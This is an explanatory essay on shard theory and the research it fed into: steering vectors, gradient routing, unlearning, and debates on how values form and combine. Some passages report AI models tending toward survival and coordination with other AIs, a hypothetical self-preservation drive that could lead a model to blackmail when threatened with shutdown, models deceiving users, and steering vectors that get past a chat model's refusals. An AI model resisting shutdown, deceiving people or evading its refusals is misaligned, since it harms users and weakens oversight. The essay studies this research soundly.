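The cheese vector led Turner to consider whether similar arithmetic could change a language model's values without retraining. After seeing the vector work in a few mazes in January 2023, he put the probability at 60%. He lowered it to 35% in early March, when other vectors failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% a few days later after better results.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, carried the idea over, first to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. They called the method activation addition. The user picks two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", and runs the model on each. At one chosen layer, the user subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The result is a steering vector, which the user multiplies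 by a chosen strength *c* and adds near the start of the next prompt:

new activations = ordinary activations + *c* × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

The model then runs as usual. Given "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continued with an insult, but with the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

In a more systematic test, Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at different layers and counted how many of the model's texts mentioned weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% did, up from about 2%. They also tried to make OPT, another language model, less abusive. Its score on an automatic toxicity rating fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its text became less fluent.

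The method often failed. The team could not find a vector for speaking French in about an hour of trying, and adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not work well. They also could not give the model a conditional instruction, such as saying a special phrase whenever it mentioned a goose.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made activation addition more dependable. They noted that the existing method did not work consistently across different behaviours and prompts. One pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways, so they used hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one that showed a behaviour and one that showed its opposite. They averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter over all the pairs, which cancels much of the noise from accidental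 differences. They then added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. Each number is the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
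| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector and subtracting it both moved the score in the intended direction. For flattery, adding the vector slightly lowered the score instead of raising it. Steering had little effect on the model's general knowledge. For three behaviours, steering also moved a model further in both directions after fine-tuning (additional training on examples) had already shifted it.

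### Did the theory "unlock" steering vectors?

In describing Team Shard's work, MATS says that shard theory "has helped unlock a range of empirical insights, including steering vectors". This could mean that the theory led these particular researchers to steering vectors, that the method depends on the theory, or that nobody would have found the method otherwise.

The claim is believable as an account of how the work came about. Turner wrote in 2023, soon after the maze results came out, that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, and that the theory had got him to the facts faster. Someone who expects a network to hold several separable motivations has a reason to try removing one of them. But Turner added that he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit the theory deserved. Some of the credit clearly belongs to earlier work on a "truth vector",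 which the team says inspired the cheese vector. In the same account, the team cheerfully dismisses literature reviews and fancy theory when there is something interesting to try at once.

The papers give reasons for the work other than shard theory. Turner and colleagues want a more efficient and reliable way to bring out abilities that language models have but users don't know how to prompt for, a gap they call an "elicitation overhang". Panickssery and colleagues want to make models helpful, honest and harmless with methods less opaque than the usual training. Neither reason requires a view about how reward builds values. The closest the GPT-2-XL paper comes to shard theory is a speculation near the end that activation addition changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities".

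Turner and colleagues explain the method's success with the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If love and hate lie at opposite ends of one direction, moving along it changes what the model writes. Other researchers had developed this hypothesis independently of shard theory, and steering would work just as well in a network that had learned a single fixed goal, as long as it represented features as directions. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that networks represent features this way, but little evidence for or against shards. A steering vector is also a poor model of a shard, because it pushes the same way in every context, while a shard is by definition active only in some.

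Steering vectors were not new in 2023 either. Researchers had added a "smile" direction to image generators in 2016, and Nishant Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for language models in 2022. Subramani and colleagues found each vector by optimisation, adjusting it step by step until the model produced a chosen sentence. Team Shard improved on this by getting a vector from a simple subtraction, which takes minutes and as few as two prompts. Kenneth Li and colleagues reached a similar method in 2023, independently according to Turner and colleagues. They compared a model's activations on true and false statements, then shifted its activations towards those for true statements. Their method needed dozens of examples but did not depend on shard theory.

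Without shard theory, language-model steering would probably have arrived at about the same time, though perhaps in a less convenient form. Turner still deserves credit for his early confidence in it. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified one of the model's internal features. Turner responded by pointing to his 2023 forecast and complaining that people cited his group's papers too little. He has called the forecast his most successful prediction. Its success doesn't confirm shard theory, since the forecast was about what adding vectors can do, not where values come from.

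### Methods further from shards

Ordinary steering requires the user to know which behaviour to look for. Andrew Mack, working with Turner, removed this requirement in 2024 with *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. His method searches for vectors of a fixed size that, when added at an early layer, change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The researcher then reads the model's output under each vector to work out what the vector does. Some of Mack's vectors made a chat model answer requests it had been refusing. MATS is more cautious about this method than about steering, saying that unsupervised discovery of a model's behaviours "may now be possible".

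This method comes closer to what shard theory needs than the other language-model methods do. It finds separate tendencies without researchers specifying them in advance, so it might be the start of the shard-finding procedure that Chan said was missing. But to identify a shard, a researcher would also have to show that reward produced the tendency and that it activates on its own in certain situations, and using a vector to force a behaviour from outside doesn't show either.

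Gradient routing, from the summer 2024 group that included Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, changes how a network is trained. Normally each training example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to all the network's weights. With gradient routing, the designer masks part of that list so that examples of a chosen kind adjust only a chosen part of the network. For instance, texts about dangerous viruses might adjust only one region. If the network comes to rely on that region for what it knows about viruses, the designer can delete the region after training and remove much of that knowledge. The group showed this in small language models. MATS stresses that the method works without perfect labels. Once a region has started to handle a topic, unlabelled examples of that topic tend to use it too.

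Gradient routing is related to shard theory in that both concern which computations an update strengthens. In shard theory, credit assignment determines this, and designers can influence it only through the rewards they choose. Gradient routing lets them control part of it directly. But the method applies to any learned ability, including knowledge that has nothing to do with reward, and it would be just as useful if trained systems had no shards.

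Distillation for unlearning has even less to do with the theory. Unlearning means making a trained model lose some ability. The usual methods train the model to stop showing the ability, but a little further training often brings it back because it was never removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the group trained a fresh network to imitate the outputs of a model that had gone through unlearning. The hidden ability doesn't appear in those outputs, so the new network has little opportunity to learn it. According to MATS, the method succeeds "for the same reason that prior deep unlearning methods failed". Training on outputs misses hidden abilities, so it fails to erase them from the original model but also avoids copying them to a new one. The group found that the new networks were much harder to retrain in the unwanted ability than the models they imitated. Turner and Cloud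 note that the paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS in 2025.

Activation addition and the work that followed would clearly have had the same methods and results without shard theory's terms, though this doesn't make the methods less valuable. The maze study is less clear-cut. Its interventions would work under any description, but shard theory supplied the prediction about straight-line distance and shaped how the team interpreted the results. The group's later experiments on reward hacking are also closer to the theory than activation addition is, because they concern what a model learns from reward.

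### Steering and gradient routing in 2025 and 2026

Research on steering has long extended well beyond Team Shard. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites activation addition in a long list of steering work, much of it from 2025, on topics such as making models follow instructions, controlling several behaviours at once and intervening only at selected layers. Anthropic computes its persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, with the same kind of subtraction that activation addition uses. People can learn about steering without encountering the word "shard" in Turner's sense.

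The limits of steering have also become clearer. In their 2023 paper, Turner and colleagues hoped it would control models more reliably and effectively than prompts could. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a later post, concludes that simply asking the model takes very little effort and works well, as a 2025 comparison had found. The post suggests that steering would be more useful when a model is trying to deceive its users, because asking it to be honest might not be enough. This is a narrower role than Turner and colleagues had hoped for, but an important one if such models appear.

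Another post, *iterative matrix steering forcing llms to rationalize*, describes Mack's work as foundational but criticises the fixed vectors that most current techniques still use. It says they work well for overall qualities such as sentiment or refusal but struggle with more structured tasks, because they push every word in the same direction regardless of context. The post instead multiplies the activations by a matrix, so that the push depends on what the model is processing. Shard theory had emphasised context-dependence from the start, but the post introduces it as an engineering fix and makes no claim about values.

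Gradient routing remains part of the original group's agenda. As of October 2026, MATS still presents it as one of the stream's main achievements, and cites both it and distillation for unlearning as examples of Cloud's interests. MATS lists these techniques separately from its invitation to formalise shard theory.

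## Is anyone still working out how shards combine?

Pope and Turner's 2022 essays don't explain how shards combine into a single agent, and a mathematical version of shard theory would have to. A person has many shards, each active in its own circumstances, but can still plan a holiday, keep a promise and sometimes decide to become a different sort of person. The gap matters for AI because good early values are of little use if they disappear once the system is clever enough to examine them.

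### Two shards and a packet of biscuits

Suppose someone has a biscuit-shard, which pushes only for biscuits, and a health-shard, which pushes only for fruit. How strongly each one pushes depends on context, and the person chooses the food with the stronger push.

| Context | Biscuit-shard | Health-shard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, with the packet open | 6 | 2 | Biscuits |
| At a desk, after reading about blood pressure | 1 | 4 | Fruit |

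Shard theory handles this reversal well. It has difficulty when the person thinks about both situations together and asks what to eat in the kitchen from now on, because the table has no row for that. Adding the strengths gives 7 for biscuits and 6 for fruit, so biscuits win. Multiplying them gives 6 and 8, so fruit wins. Perhaps the contexts should count equally, with the strengths in each converted to shares (75% and 25% in the kitchen, 20% and 80% at the desk). Then fruit wins narrowly, by 1.05 to 0.95. But if the kitchen counts double because the person spends twice as long there, biscuits win again.

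Nobody could settle this by watching the person eat. If the strengths at the desk were 2 and 8 instead of 1 and 4, the person would make the same choice there, but adding would now favour fruit by 10 to 8. Even the right total would only predict what the person will choose, not whether they endorse that choice, since people often give in to urges they would rather not have.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, an outsider's early attempt to quantify the theory, runs into the same problem. Its model has one shard for doughnuts and another for being thin. A doughnut in the room gives the first shard 10 bids, and a doughnut next door gives it 5. With doughnuts in both places, the shard has 15 bids if the bids add and 50 if they multiply, and the author doesn't know which is right. It is also unclear whether a second doughnut in the same room should count as much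 as the first.

The author proposed finding out by training an agent on a grid of squares containing doughnuts and mirrors. Eating a doughnut would earn a reward of 1, followed several steps later by a penalty of 10. The proposal sensibly counts the model as wrong if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does, or if the best such function merely lists a move for every situation. A shard model that passed would have compressed the agent's behaviour, unlike the numbers in the biscuit example.

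### Ngo's objection and Turner's reply

Turner explained why he had stopped writing about the theory in a reply to criticism from Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has since left OpenAI to work independently. The central essay had said that shards are not full subagents, and that most of them are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Ngo thought this discarded the most useful part of the idea. He wanted an account of the continuum from heuristics to agents, in which small parts join into larger ones that pursue goals more deliberately. For example, ordinary moral feelings such as concern for other people's welfare can combine into a utilitarian outlook that judges everything by one principle. Ngo pointed out that Marvin Minsky had already described intelligence in this general way in *Society of Mind* in 1986.

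Another reader in the thread described the same gap differently. Shard theory begins with simple rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", and later describes shards that negotiate with one another as if they were rational agents with beliefs and desires. The reader asked what happens in between. People had always found it mysterious how a bag of heuristics could turn into an agent, and shard theory seemed to have moved that mystery inside the head.

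Turner told Ngo that he had not ignored the question and had once written about it in some detail. He also mentioned his essay on diamonds and a comment thread, but as less closely related, because they dealt with whether an agent's shards might converge on a utility function. In an earlier exchange with the other reader, he had conceded "a substantial gap" and said that he had more models he hadn't published and was writing pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for how a shard-based agent might plan reflectively. In October 2024 he still described the interesting parts of the theory as unexplored, so the pseudocode evidently didn't close the gap.

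In the comment thread, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked Turner whether the shards would eventually agree on a utility function, or one coalition would overpower the rest, leaving the kind of maximiser that people had worried about before shard theory. Turner agreed that many shard-based minds would end up as something like utility maximisers, but he thought the shards would choose the utility function to serve what they already cared about.

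Turner imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If its dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, it does worse and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Both shards therefore gain from an arrangement that keeps them from interfering with each other. Turner added that they would reject any utility function that they could foresee leading to an absurd outcome, such as a universe filled with objects that only technically count as dogs and diamonds.

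This is a good argument when both shards can gain, but with biscuits against fruit, anything that gives one shard more gives the other less. Many arrangements waste nothing, and Turner's argument gives no way to choose between them. Dai also worried that the shards might be too stupid to pick a good function, that competition might push the AI into becoming an optimiser before it was ready, and that even a function that suited the AI's shards perfectly might not suit people.

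### The plan for an AI that values diamonds

Turner's essay on diamonds proposed training an AI so that a diamond-shard forms early and survives as the AI becomes more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a short critique, in which he made several separate objections:

- Training that is only about diamonds never teaches the AI to think. Training that does teach it to think will also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.
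- The AI may latch on to something close to diamonds instead, such as glittering things or being near a diamond.
- When the AI reflects on its conflicting shards, small differences in how it resolves the conflicts may decide which values are left.

The mouse in Team Shard's maze study, which headed for the corner as well as the cheese, gives some support to the second objection.

The third objection concerns how shards combine. Soares noted that many people could not kill a hundred thousand others one at a time but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or to care about nearby people as little as distant ones. He also described a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the unease may be what survives reflection, so the larger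 number in the biscuit example need not determine the outcome.

Turner agreed that reflection seemed sensitive in some ways, but argued that an AI with diamond values would avoid letting them fall apart because that would lead to fewer diamonds. He thought this argument was pretty strong but wanted more serious work on it, such as "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

This answer applies equally to every shard. Losing the biscuit-shard leads to fewer biscuits, and losing a shard for glittering things leads to less glitter, so each shard has a reason to resist its own removal. The answer therefore can't explain why the diamond-shard in particular survives, though it does make a total collapse of the AI's early values less likely.

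Soares also complained that Turner had changed the problem. Researchers at his institute had set the challenge of designing an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, even in an unrealistic model with unlimited computing power, because they would learn from the solution how to aim a mind at a target. Turner's plan might at best produce an AI that makes a fair amount of diamond and spends much of its effort on other things. Soares granted that this would be some progress. Shard theorists never expected a useful AI to have only one aim, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as success.

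A different critic argued that aligning AI through shard theory requires "magic", meaning steps that people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do. The main example was the order of training. If the environments are all simple, the agent can learn rules that never refer to people. But if they become complex too quickly, training may fail or the agent may pick up rules that merely beat doing nothing. A middle course may work, but the critic asked how anyone could confirm that it exists or that they had found it.

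Turner disliked the word "magic" and suggested "free parameters", meaning settings that the theory leaves open. He pointed out that he had listed many of the same open questions and had proposed studying training schedules in video games. He also thought that value formation might be robust, in which case most reasonable choices would work, whether or not anybody could prove it beforehand.

The critic asked how anyone would learn that, and Turner accepted that becoming highly confident would take more information. The critic admitted being vague about whether the missing research was necessary for success or only for confidence. But the critic still had a good point about robustness. A result is only ever robust to some range of choices, and people who think about training in the wrong terms may vary the settings that matter. Even if Turner is right that alignment is easy, a developer would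 be unwise to rely on it without a theory of how conflicts between shards will be resolved.

### Outsiders' attempts to supply a planner

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment writer, tried to reconcile shard theory with the feeling that, underneath, each person wants something fairly constant. He found the basic theory too rigid, because it implies that a new shard should rarely outweigh old ones that have had years of reinforcement. Yet someone who reads a convincing proof that pigs are sentient may give up pork, and a person trapped in a totalitarian state can pretend to have whatever values the authorities demand. Ruthenis argued that in such cases some part of the person reasons out a new policy and carries it out, bypassing the usual contest between shards.

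He therefore added a planner that tries to satisfy the weighted sum of the shards' preferences. The planner might be separate from the shards, proposing steps of a plan for them to vote on and learning from the votes. It might also be a bloc of advanced shards that specialise in planning, or something in between. In any case, it first has to interpret the shards, because many of them are only reflexes. Someone who panics on seeing a spider may treat the panic as a nuisance to get rid of or as a real dislike of spiders. A person brought up with strict moral habits may keep them as absolute rules, or may decide that the habits were meant to make people happy and become a utilitarian.

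This is a more convincing picture of a reflective person than a pure contest of strengths. It also explains why two people with similar upbringings can reason their way to different principles. But Ruthenis ended by asking which procedures can turn reflexes into values and how many different results they allow. The weights in the sum are also unresolved, and in the biscuit example the whole dispute was about them. He had discussed the work with Turner, Foster and Pope, so the theory's originators were then in contact with people trying to extend it.

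*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) stayed closer to how networks operate. It treated shards as circuits that compete through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Each shard raises or lowers the scores of possible actions without needing information about the others. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the post suggested that this might encourage separate, shard-like circuits. But its author was unsure how "shard coalitions" could arise from such a competition. The post also noted that almost no one had studied the internal workings of reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients. The mouse's network, which Team Shard analyzed the following year, was small.

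### The invitation to formalise shard theory

As of November 2026, MATS still asked "theory-minded" applicants to Team Shard to help formalise the theory, and called the time "ripe" for it. It directed them to an online comment with initial thoughts. MATS had carried the same invitation since at least December 2025, so it shows that the mentors would welcome the work but not that anyone is doing it. No resulting paper or project is easy to find.

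Turner and Cloud don't mention formalisation in *team shard alignment mentorship from turntrout and alex*, their call for applicants for summer 2026. The former trainees they quote did experimental work on steering vectors, gradient routing, distillation and a training method intended to stop models exploiting flaws in their instructions. Someone may be working on the mathematics privately, but a group that wanted to attract theorists would probably have said so in its call.

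At least one later author from outside the original group has tried to make the definition of a shard precise. In the original wording, a shard consists of "contextually activated computations" that come from similar past reinforcement events. The author replaced both halves of this definition with things that can be measured. For the computations, the author used directions in parameter space, which are particular combinations of changes to a network's weights. Researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire, two organisations that study the insides of networks, have developed ways to find such directions. For the reinforcement events, the author used the updates that reinforcement learning makes to the network, which a program can record.

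The author described these choices as somewhat arbitrary and mainly wanted something that would run as code. Even so, the definition is the kind of step that Chan found missing in 2022, because two people who applied it to the same network could compare their results. It does not cover how shards combine, but it is a reasonable place to begin because a researcher would need a list of shards before testing any rule for combining them.

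### Coalitions of subagents

Ngo later worked on the question himself. His post *Coalitional agency* starts from his earlier argument that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic until they converge on maximising something trivial. He then considers why this might not happen, including that AIs may protect the goals they already have. This is close to Turner's reply about diamonds, but Ngo bases it on the general usefulness of keeping one's goals, which holds however the goals arose.

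In later work, Ngo asks what a group of agents would become if they merged. The standard answer is a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo objects that no choice of weights makes such an agent value a fair split for its own sake. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, there are ten cakes, and the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. Giving Alice everything scores 6, splitting the cakes equally scores 5, and giving Bob everything scores 4, so the merged agent gives Alice all ten. With equal weights, every way of dividing the cakes between them scores the same.

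Ngo proposes that the parties agree on a decision procedure, ideally one that nobody can exploit by lying, such as "I cut, you choose." For an agent with many parts, he suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs and votes to settle values. To choose actions, the parts would hold an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner would collect the resulting reward. A part that bid more than it expected to earn would lose by it. These bids are actual offers to pay, whereas Pope and Turner used bidding as a metaphor for a learned push toward an action.

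Commenters defended the standard answer. One said that if Alice values cake in proportion to the amount she gets, she should accept an even chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes, and that if each extra cake mattered less to her than the last, a weighted average could still produce a split. Ngo agreed but replied that such deals fail under realistic conditions, because each side has a reason to misstate how much it would give up and the loser has a reason to back out. Another commenter argued that any merger that wastes nothing will still produce a utility maximiser, or a coin toss between several. Dai had suggested roughly the same thing to Turner, and the issue remains unsettled.

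Ngo's proposals may not carry over to shards. He worries about parts deceiving one another, which they can do only if they have private information. One of the central essay's authors guessed in discussion that even the most advanced shards would not have private world models. If that is right, a health-shard can't mislead a biscuit-shard about what is in the cupboard, and many of the safeguards against lying are unnecessary. If shards do become strategic, Ngo's work describes what they might do next, but how they develop from reflexes into parts that can negotiate still needs to be explained.

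*Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical description of agents composed of other agents. Its standard for such a description is more demanding, because the whole and its parts must be the same type of thing. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. By design, the original shard theory doesn't meet this standard either, since Pope and Turner said that most shards fall well short of being agents. Ngo also prefers a theory that works at every scale, from parts of a mind up to countries. He and the shard theorists therefore disagree about what the parts are as well as how to combine them.

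Exact rules for combining parts exist. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents agents as probability distributions and examines how several can form one coherent agent. One such agent in a language model might be a tendency towards self-preservation, which could lead to blackmail when someone threatens to shut the model down. The paper draws on research into opinion pooling, the merging of several people's probabilities into one set. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them so that they sum to 1.

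The two rules can favour different options. Add an oat bar to the biscuits and fruit, and give both shards a weight of one half:

| Option | Biscuit-shard alone | Health-shard alone | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | 70% | 2% | 36% | 23% |
| Fruit | 2% | 70% | 36% | 23% |
| Oat bar | 28% | 28% | 28% | 54% |

Linear pooling works like tossing a coin to decide which shard chooses, so the oat bar, as the compromise, comes last. Logarithmic pooling gives each shard a near-veto, and the oat bar wins because neither shard strongly opposes it. The softmax picture of shards also leads to the logarithmic rule, because a softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, so adding two shards' scores has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities.

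The paper provides a respectable candidate for the rule that the 2022 essays left out, but it only covers how an agent pools its subagents at a fixed time, using a given set of weights. The biscuit eater's problem is that the weights change between the desk and the kitchen.

A different group at MATS is working on that problem. In *Richard Ngo*, a description of the projects he supervises there, Ngo says that existing frameworks don't describe agents that model, threaten or merge with one another well. As of March 2026, his trainees' recent projects included one that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a mixed-motive game, in which their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The self at the desk and the self in the kitchen would fit this description well. Such a game can take the players and their preferences as given, whereas a formal shard theory would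 also have to derive them from a history of rewards.

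## What became of the claims about human values?

Shard theory's account of people assumes that most of the cortex learns its contents from scratch rather than having them specified by genes. An evolutionary psychologist disputed that assumption soon after the central essay appeared, and Turner has since become less sure of an argument he built on it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose ideas about the brain helped inspire the theory, is still working on how inborn rewards lead to human values.

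### Can genes reach the idea of death?

In July 2022, Turner argued that genes can't directly install most human values. He began with the example of programmers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network the concept will form or what it will look like. The programmers therefore can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are.

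Turner thought genes face the same obstacle. A person's concept of death forms through learning, in neurons that differ from person to person, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear. He said the same of circuits for detecting thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue arrive at predictable places. He found an inborn detector for cute faces, connected to the retina, plausible. If he is right, love of family has to come from simple circuits like these plus a lot of learning.

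One commenter replied that genes wouldn't need to specify where a concept is in the brain. They could encode a few crude pictures of trees, and once the brain had developed, a circuit could find the neuron that responds most strongly to them. The commenter didn't believe this happens, but it shows a way around the obstacle.

Turner had considered another way around the problem, in which concepts form at predictable places relative to one another. He objected that the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss that concept in blind people, yet they care about others. This is also a difficulty for the tree pictures, though sounds could serve the same purpose.

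At first Turner gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had built a detector for thoughts about other people. He raised this to about 8% after talking to Ngo, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of experiments on gradient routing by his own group, Team Shard. Gradient routing steers what a network learns about a topic to a particular region. If genes can do the same in the brain, they might encode roughly where a concept will end up. Turner said it wasn't clear that they can, and he still thought his argument against such a detector was more likely right than wrong.

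### What twin studies find

In a critique published in October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist described shard theory as a relatively "blank slate" view of the mind, one that attributes what people are like mostly to upbringing and culture. His evidence came from behaviour genetics, which studies how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour. The field's main measure is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is due to genetic differences.

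Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest method splits the variation into three parts: genes, the family environment that siblings share, and everything else. It then assumes that:

- identical twins' correlation = genes + shared environment
- fraternal twins' correlation = ½ × genes + shared environment

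Suppose identical twins' scores on a test of conservatism correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4. The shared environment accounts for 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including luck and measurement error.

The critic gave these figures, among many others:

| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Average of 17,804 human traits | 49% |
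| Political values | about 40% |
| The "Big Five" personality traits | about 40% |
| Intelligence in infancy | about 20% |
| Intelligence in adulthood | about 80% |
| Average of behavioural traits in other animals | 24% |

The first figure comes from a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins. The critic also listed studies that found that moral intuitions, religiosity and food preferences are heritable.

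Heritability estimates vary by method. According to Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, one method gives about 50% and another can give 5% or less. For personality, he thinks studies that look directly at genes give low estimates mostly because they miss the effects of genes acting in combination. These combinations also distort the simple twin calculation, since fraternal twins share only about a quarter of pairs of genes. But few people on either side doubt that genes influence what people value.

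### Heritable does not mean hard-coded

The twin calculation doesn't show how genes have their effects. Byrnes notes that people have two arms because of their genes, but the number of arms may have low heritability because the exceptions are mostly due to accidents. Divorce, by contrast, is heritable, presumably because genes affect personality and looks, which affect marriages. He also repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society starves and bullies red-haired children, so the genes for red hair look like genes for low intelligence.

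Moore and Shenk (2016) argue in *The heritability fallacy* that heritability doesn't show what causes a trait or how much genes influence its development. Eric Turkheimer, a leading behaviour geneticist, is less hostile to the concept, but in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* (2024) he also denies that a heritable trait is somehow programmed into the genes. The critic of shard theory himself noted that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how a trait develops. Turner's argument was about development, so the heritability figures can't refute it.

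Pope similarly replied that the theory was about how genes influence values, and that it predicted no particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability. It seems to be heritable, but our distant ancestors were under little pressure to be good at mathematics, so he doubted that genes hard-code it. They might instead adjust how well certain brain regions learn, or how neurons initially connect.

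One of the critic's two better arguments was that brain-imaging studies find genetic influences on connections throughout the cortex, which seems to contradict the claim that the cortex starts out random. Byrnes answered that the claim is only about local wiring. Genes may fix which regions connect to which, just as an engineer decides how the layers of an image-recognition network connect before training. The network still has to learn everything it knows about images.

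The other argument was that heritability often rises with age. If genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience does the rest, genetic influence should fade as people grow up. Byrnes had an explanation for this as well, which he set out more fully a few months later in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023). He argues that people inherit different reward functions, the inborn rules that determine what their brains find rewarding. Someone might be born with a reward function that makes authoritarian ideas appealing, but a sheltered child may never hear any. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has had more chances to find ideas that suit her.

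The same post explains why parents have so little lasting effect. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that inner reward 3,000 times a day, each time at exactly the right moment. Parents may praise the child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even like the praise.

This is a good defence of the view that people learn their values, but it counts against thesis 6 in Chan's list, that values depend heavily on the path of training. Byrnes thinks most adults end up with whatever suits their reward functions, because they try so many ways of living. He allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. Twin and adoption studies support his view, since they usually find that growing up in the same home makes adults hardly any more alike.

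About half the variation in adult traits is due to neither genes nor the shared home, so individual experiences could still matter a great deal, but nobody has identified which ones. Byrnes cites a 2000 review by Turkheimer and Mary Waldron of measurable differences between siblings' lives, such as their friends, their teachers and how their parents treated them. None had an effect distinguishable from zero. Shard theorists had hoped to learn from human development how to shape an AI's values through its rewards. The human evidence gives them little to copy, although AI developers have an advantage over parents because they control the reward itself.

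The critic also objected more generally that animals of many species reliably come to avoid predators, find mates and recognise kin, so the details of brain development can't limit evolution very much. Turner agreed that evolution had made people afraid when death seems likely and inclined to favour their own group, and denied only that it had done so with a circuit for the abstract thought. By the end of the exchange, he believed that he and the critic broadly agreed on most points. One of the theory's originators also said that its account of how shards form didn't depend on the assumption about the cortex, though he would trust the account less without it.

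### Conscious control and social learning

When Chan summarised the theory in 2022, he said he didn't know enough neuroscience or psychology to judge its claims about people, and asked to hear from experts. Rishika Bose responded in *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024). Bose had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science and wrote the piece for an AI safety course, so it is a student's overview rather than the expert assessment Chan wanted.

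Bose found that the theory fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to things that have accompanied reward. In a 2016 experiment, Brian Anderson and colleagues saw roughly what shard theory predicts. People searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money later caught their attention at once, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical that the brain's reward system uses.

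But conditioning is only one kind of learning. Bose's main complaint was that shard theory neglects top-down influences, such as deciding to concentrate on a lecture. Neuroscientists distinguish between a brain network that reacts to whatever stands out and one that directs attention according to a person's goals. Someone may reach for a carton of juice, remember that it belongs to a colleague and stop. Bose thought that conscious reasoning of this kind also combines experiences from different contexts into a single outlook, and so makes values less local than the theory suggests.

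She also doubted the theory's account of bidding, because she saw no way for the reward system to control what a person is conscious of, such as a memory of drinking juice.

"Neglects" is slightly too strong, because shard theory does include a planner, but Bose's review makes the gap in its account of planning look more serious. Her argument about brain structure is weaker. She pointed out that a dog with the same experiences as a person would end up with different values, and took this as evidence against the claim that architecture matters little. But dogs presumably also have different inborn rewards, which under shard theory would lead to different values.

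Social learning is a harder problem for the theory. Bose noted that people start imitating others as babies, and that most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. A commenter on the theory made a similar point about language. On this view, inborn drives give people a starting point, but they learn most of their values as abstract ideas and connect them through words, so a person can care about justice without ever having received a reward from it like the taste of sugar.

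Shard theorists could reply that people learn the concept of justice by predicting what others say, and that reward then attaches to it. But they would need to say which reward, and although other people's approval is an obvious candidate, the 2022 essays didn't explain how a brain recognises approval or why approval should be rewarding. CHAI's example of the friend's smile takes both for granted.

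### Byrnes's work on social drives

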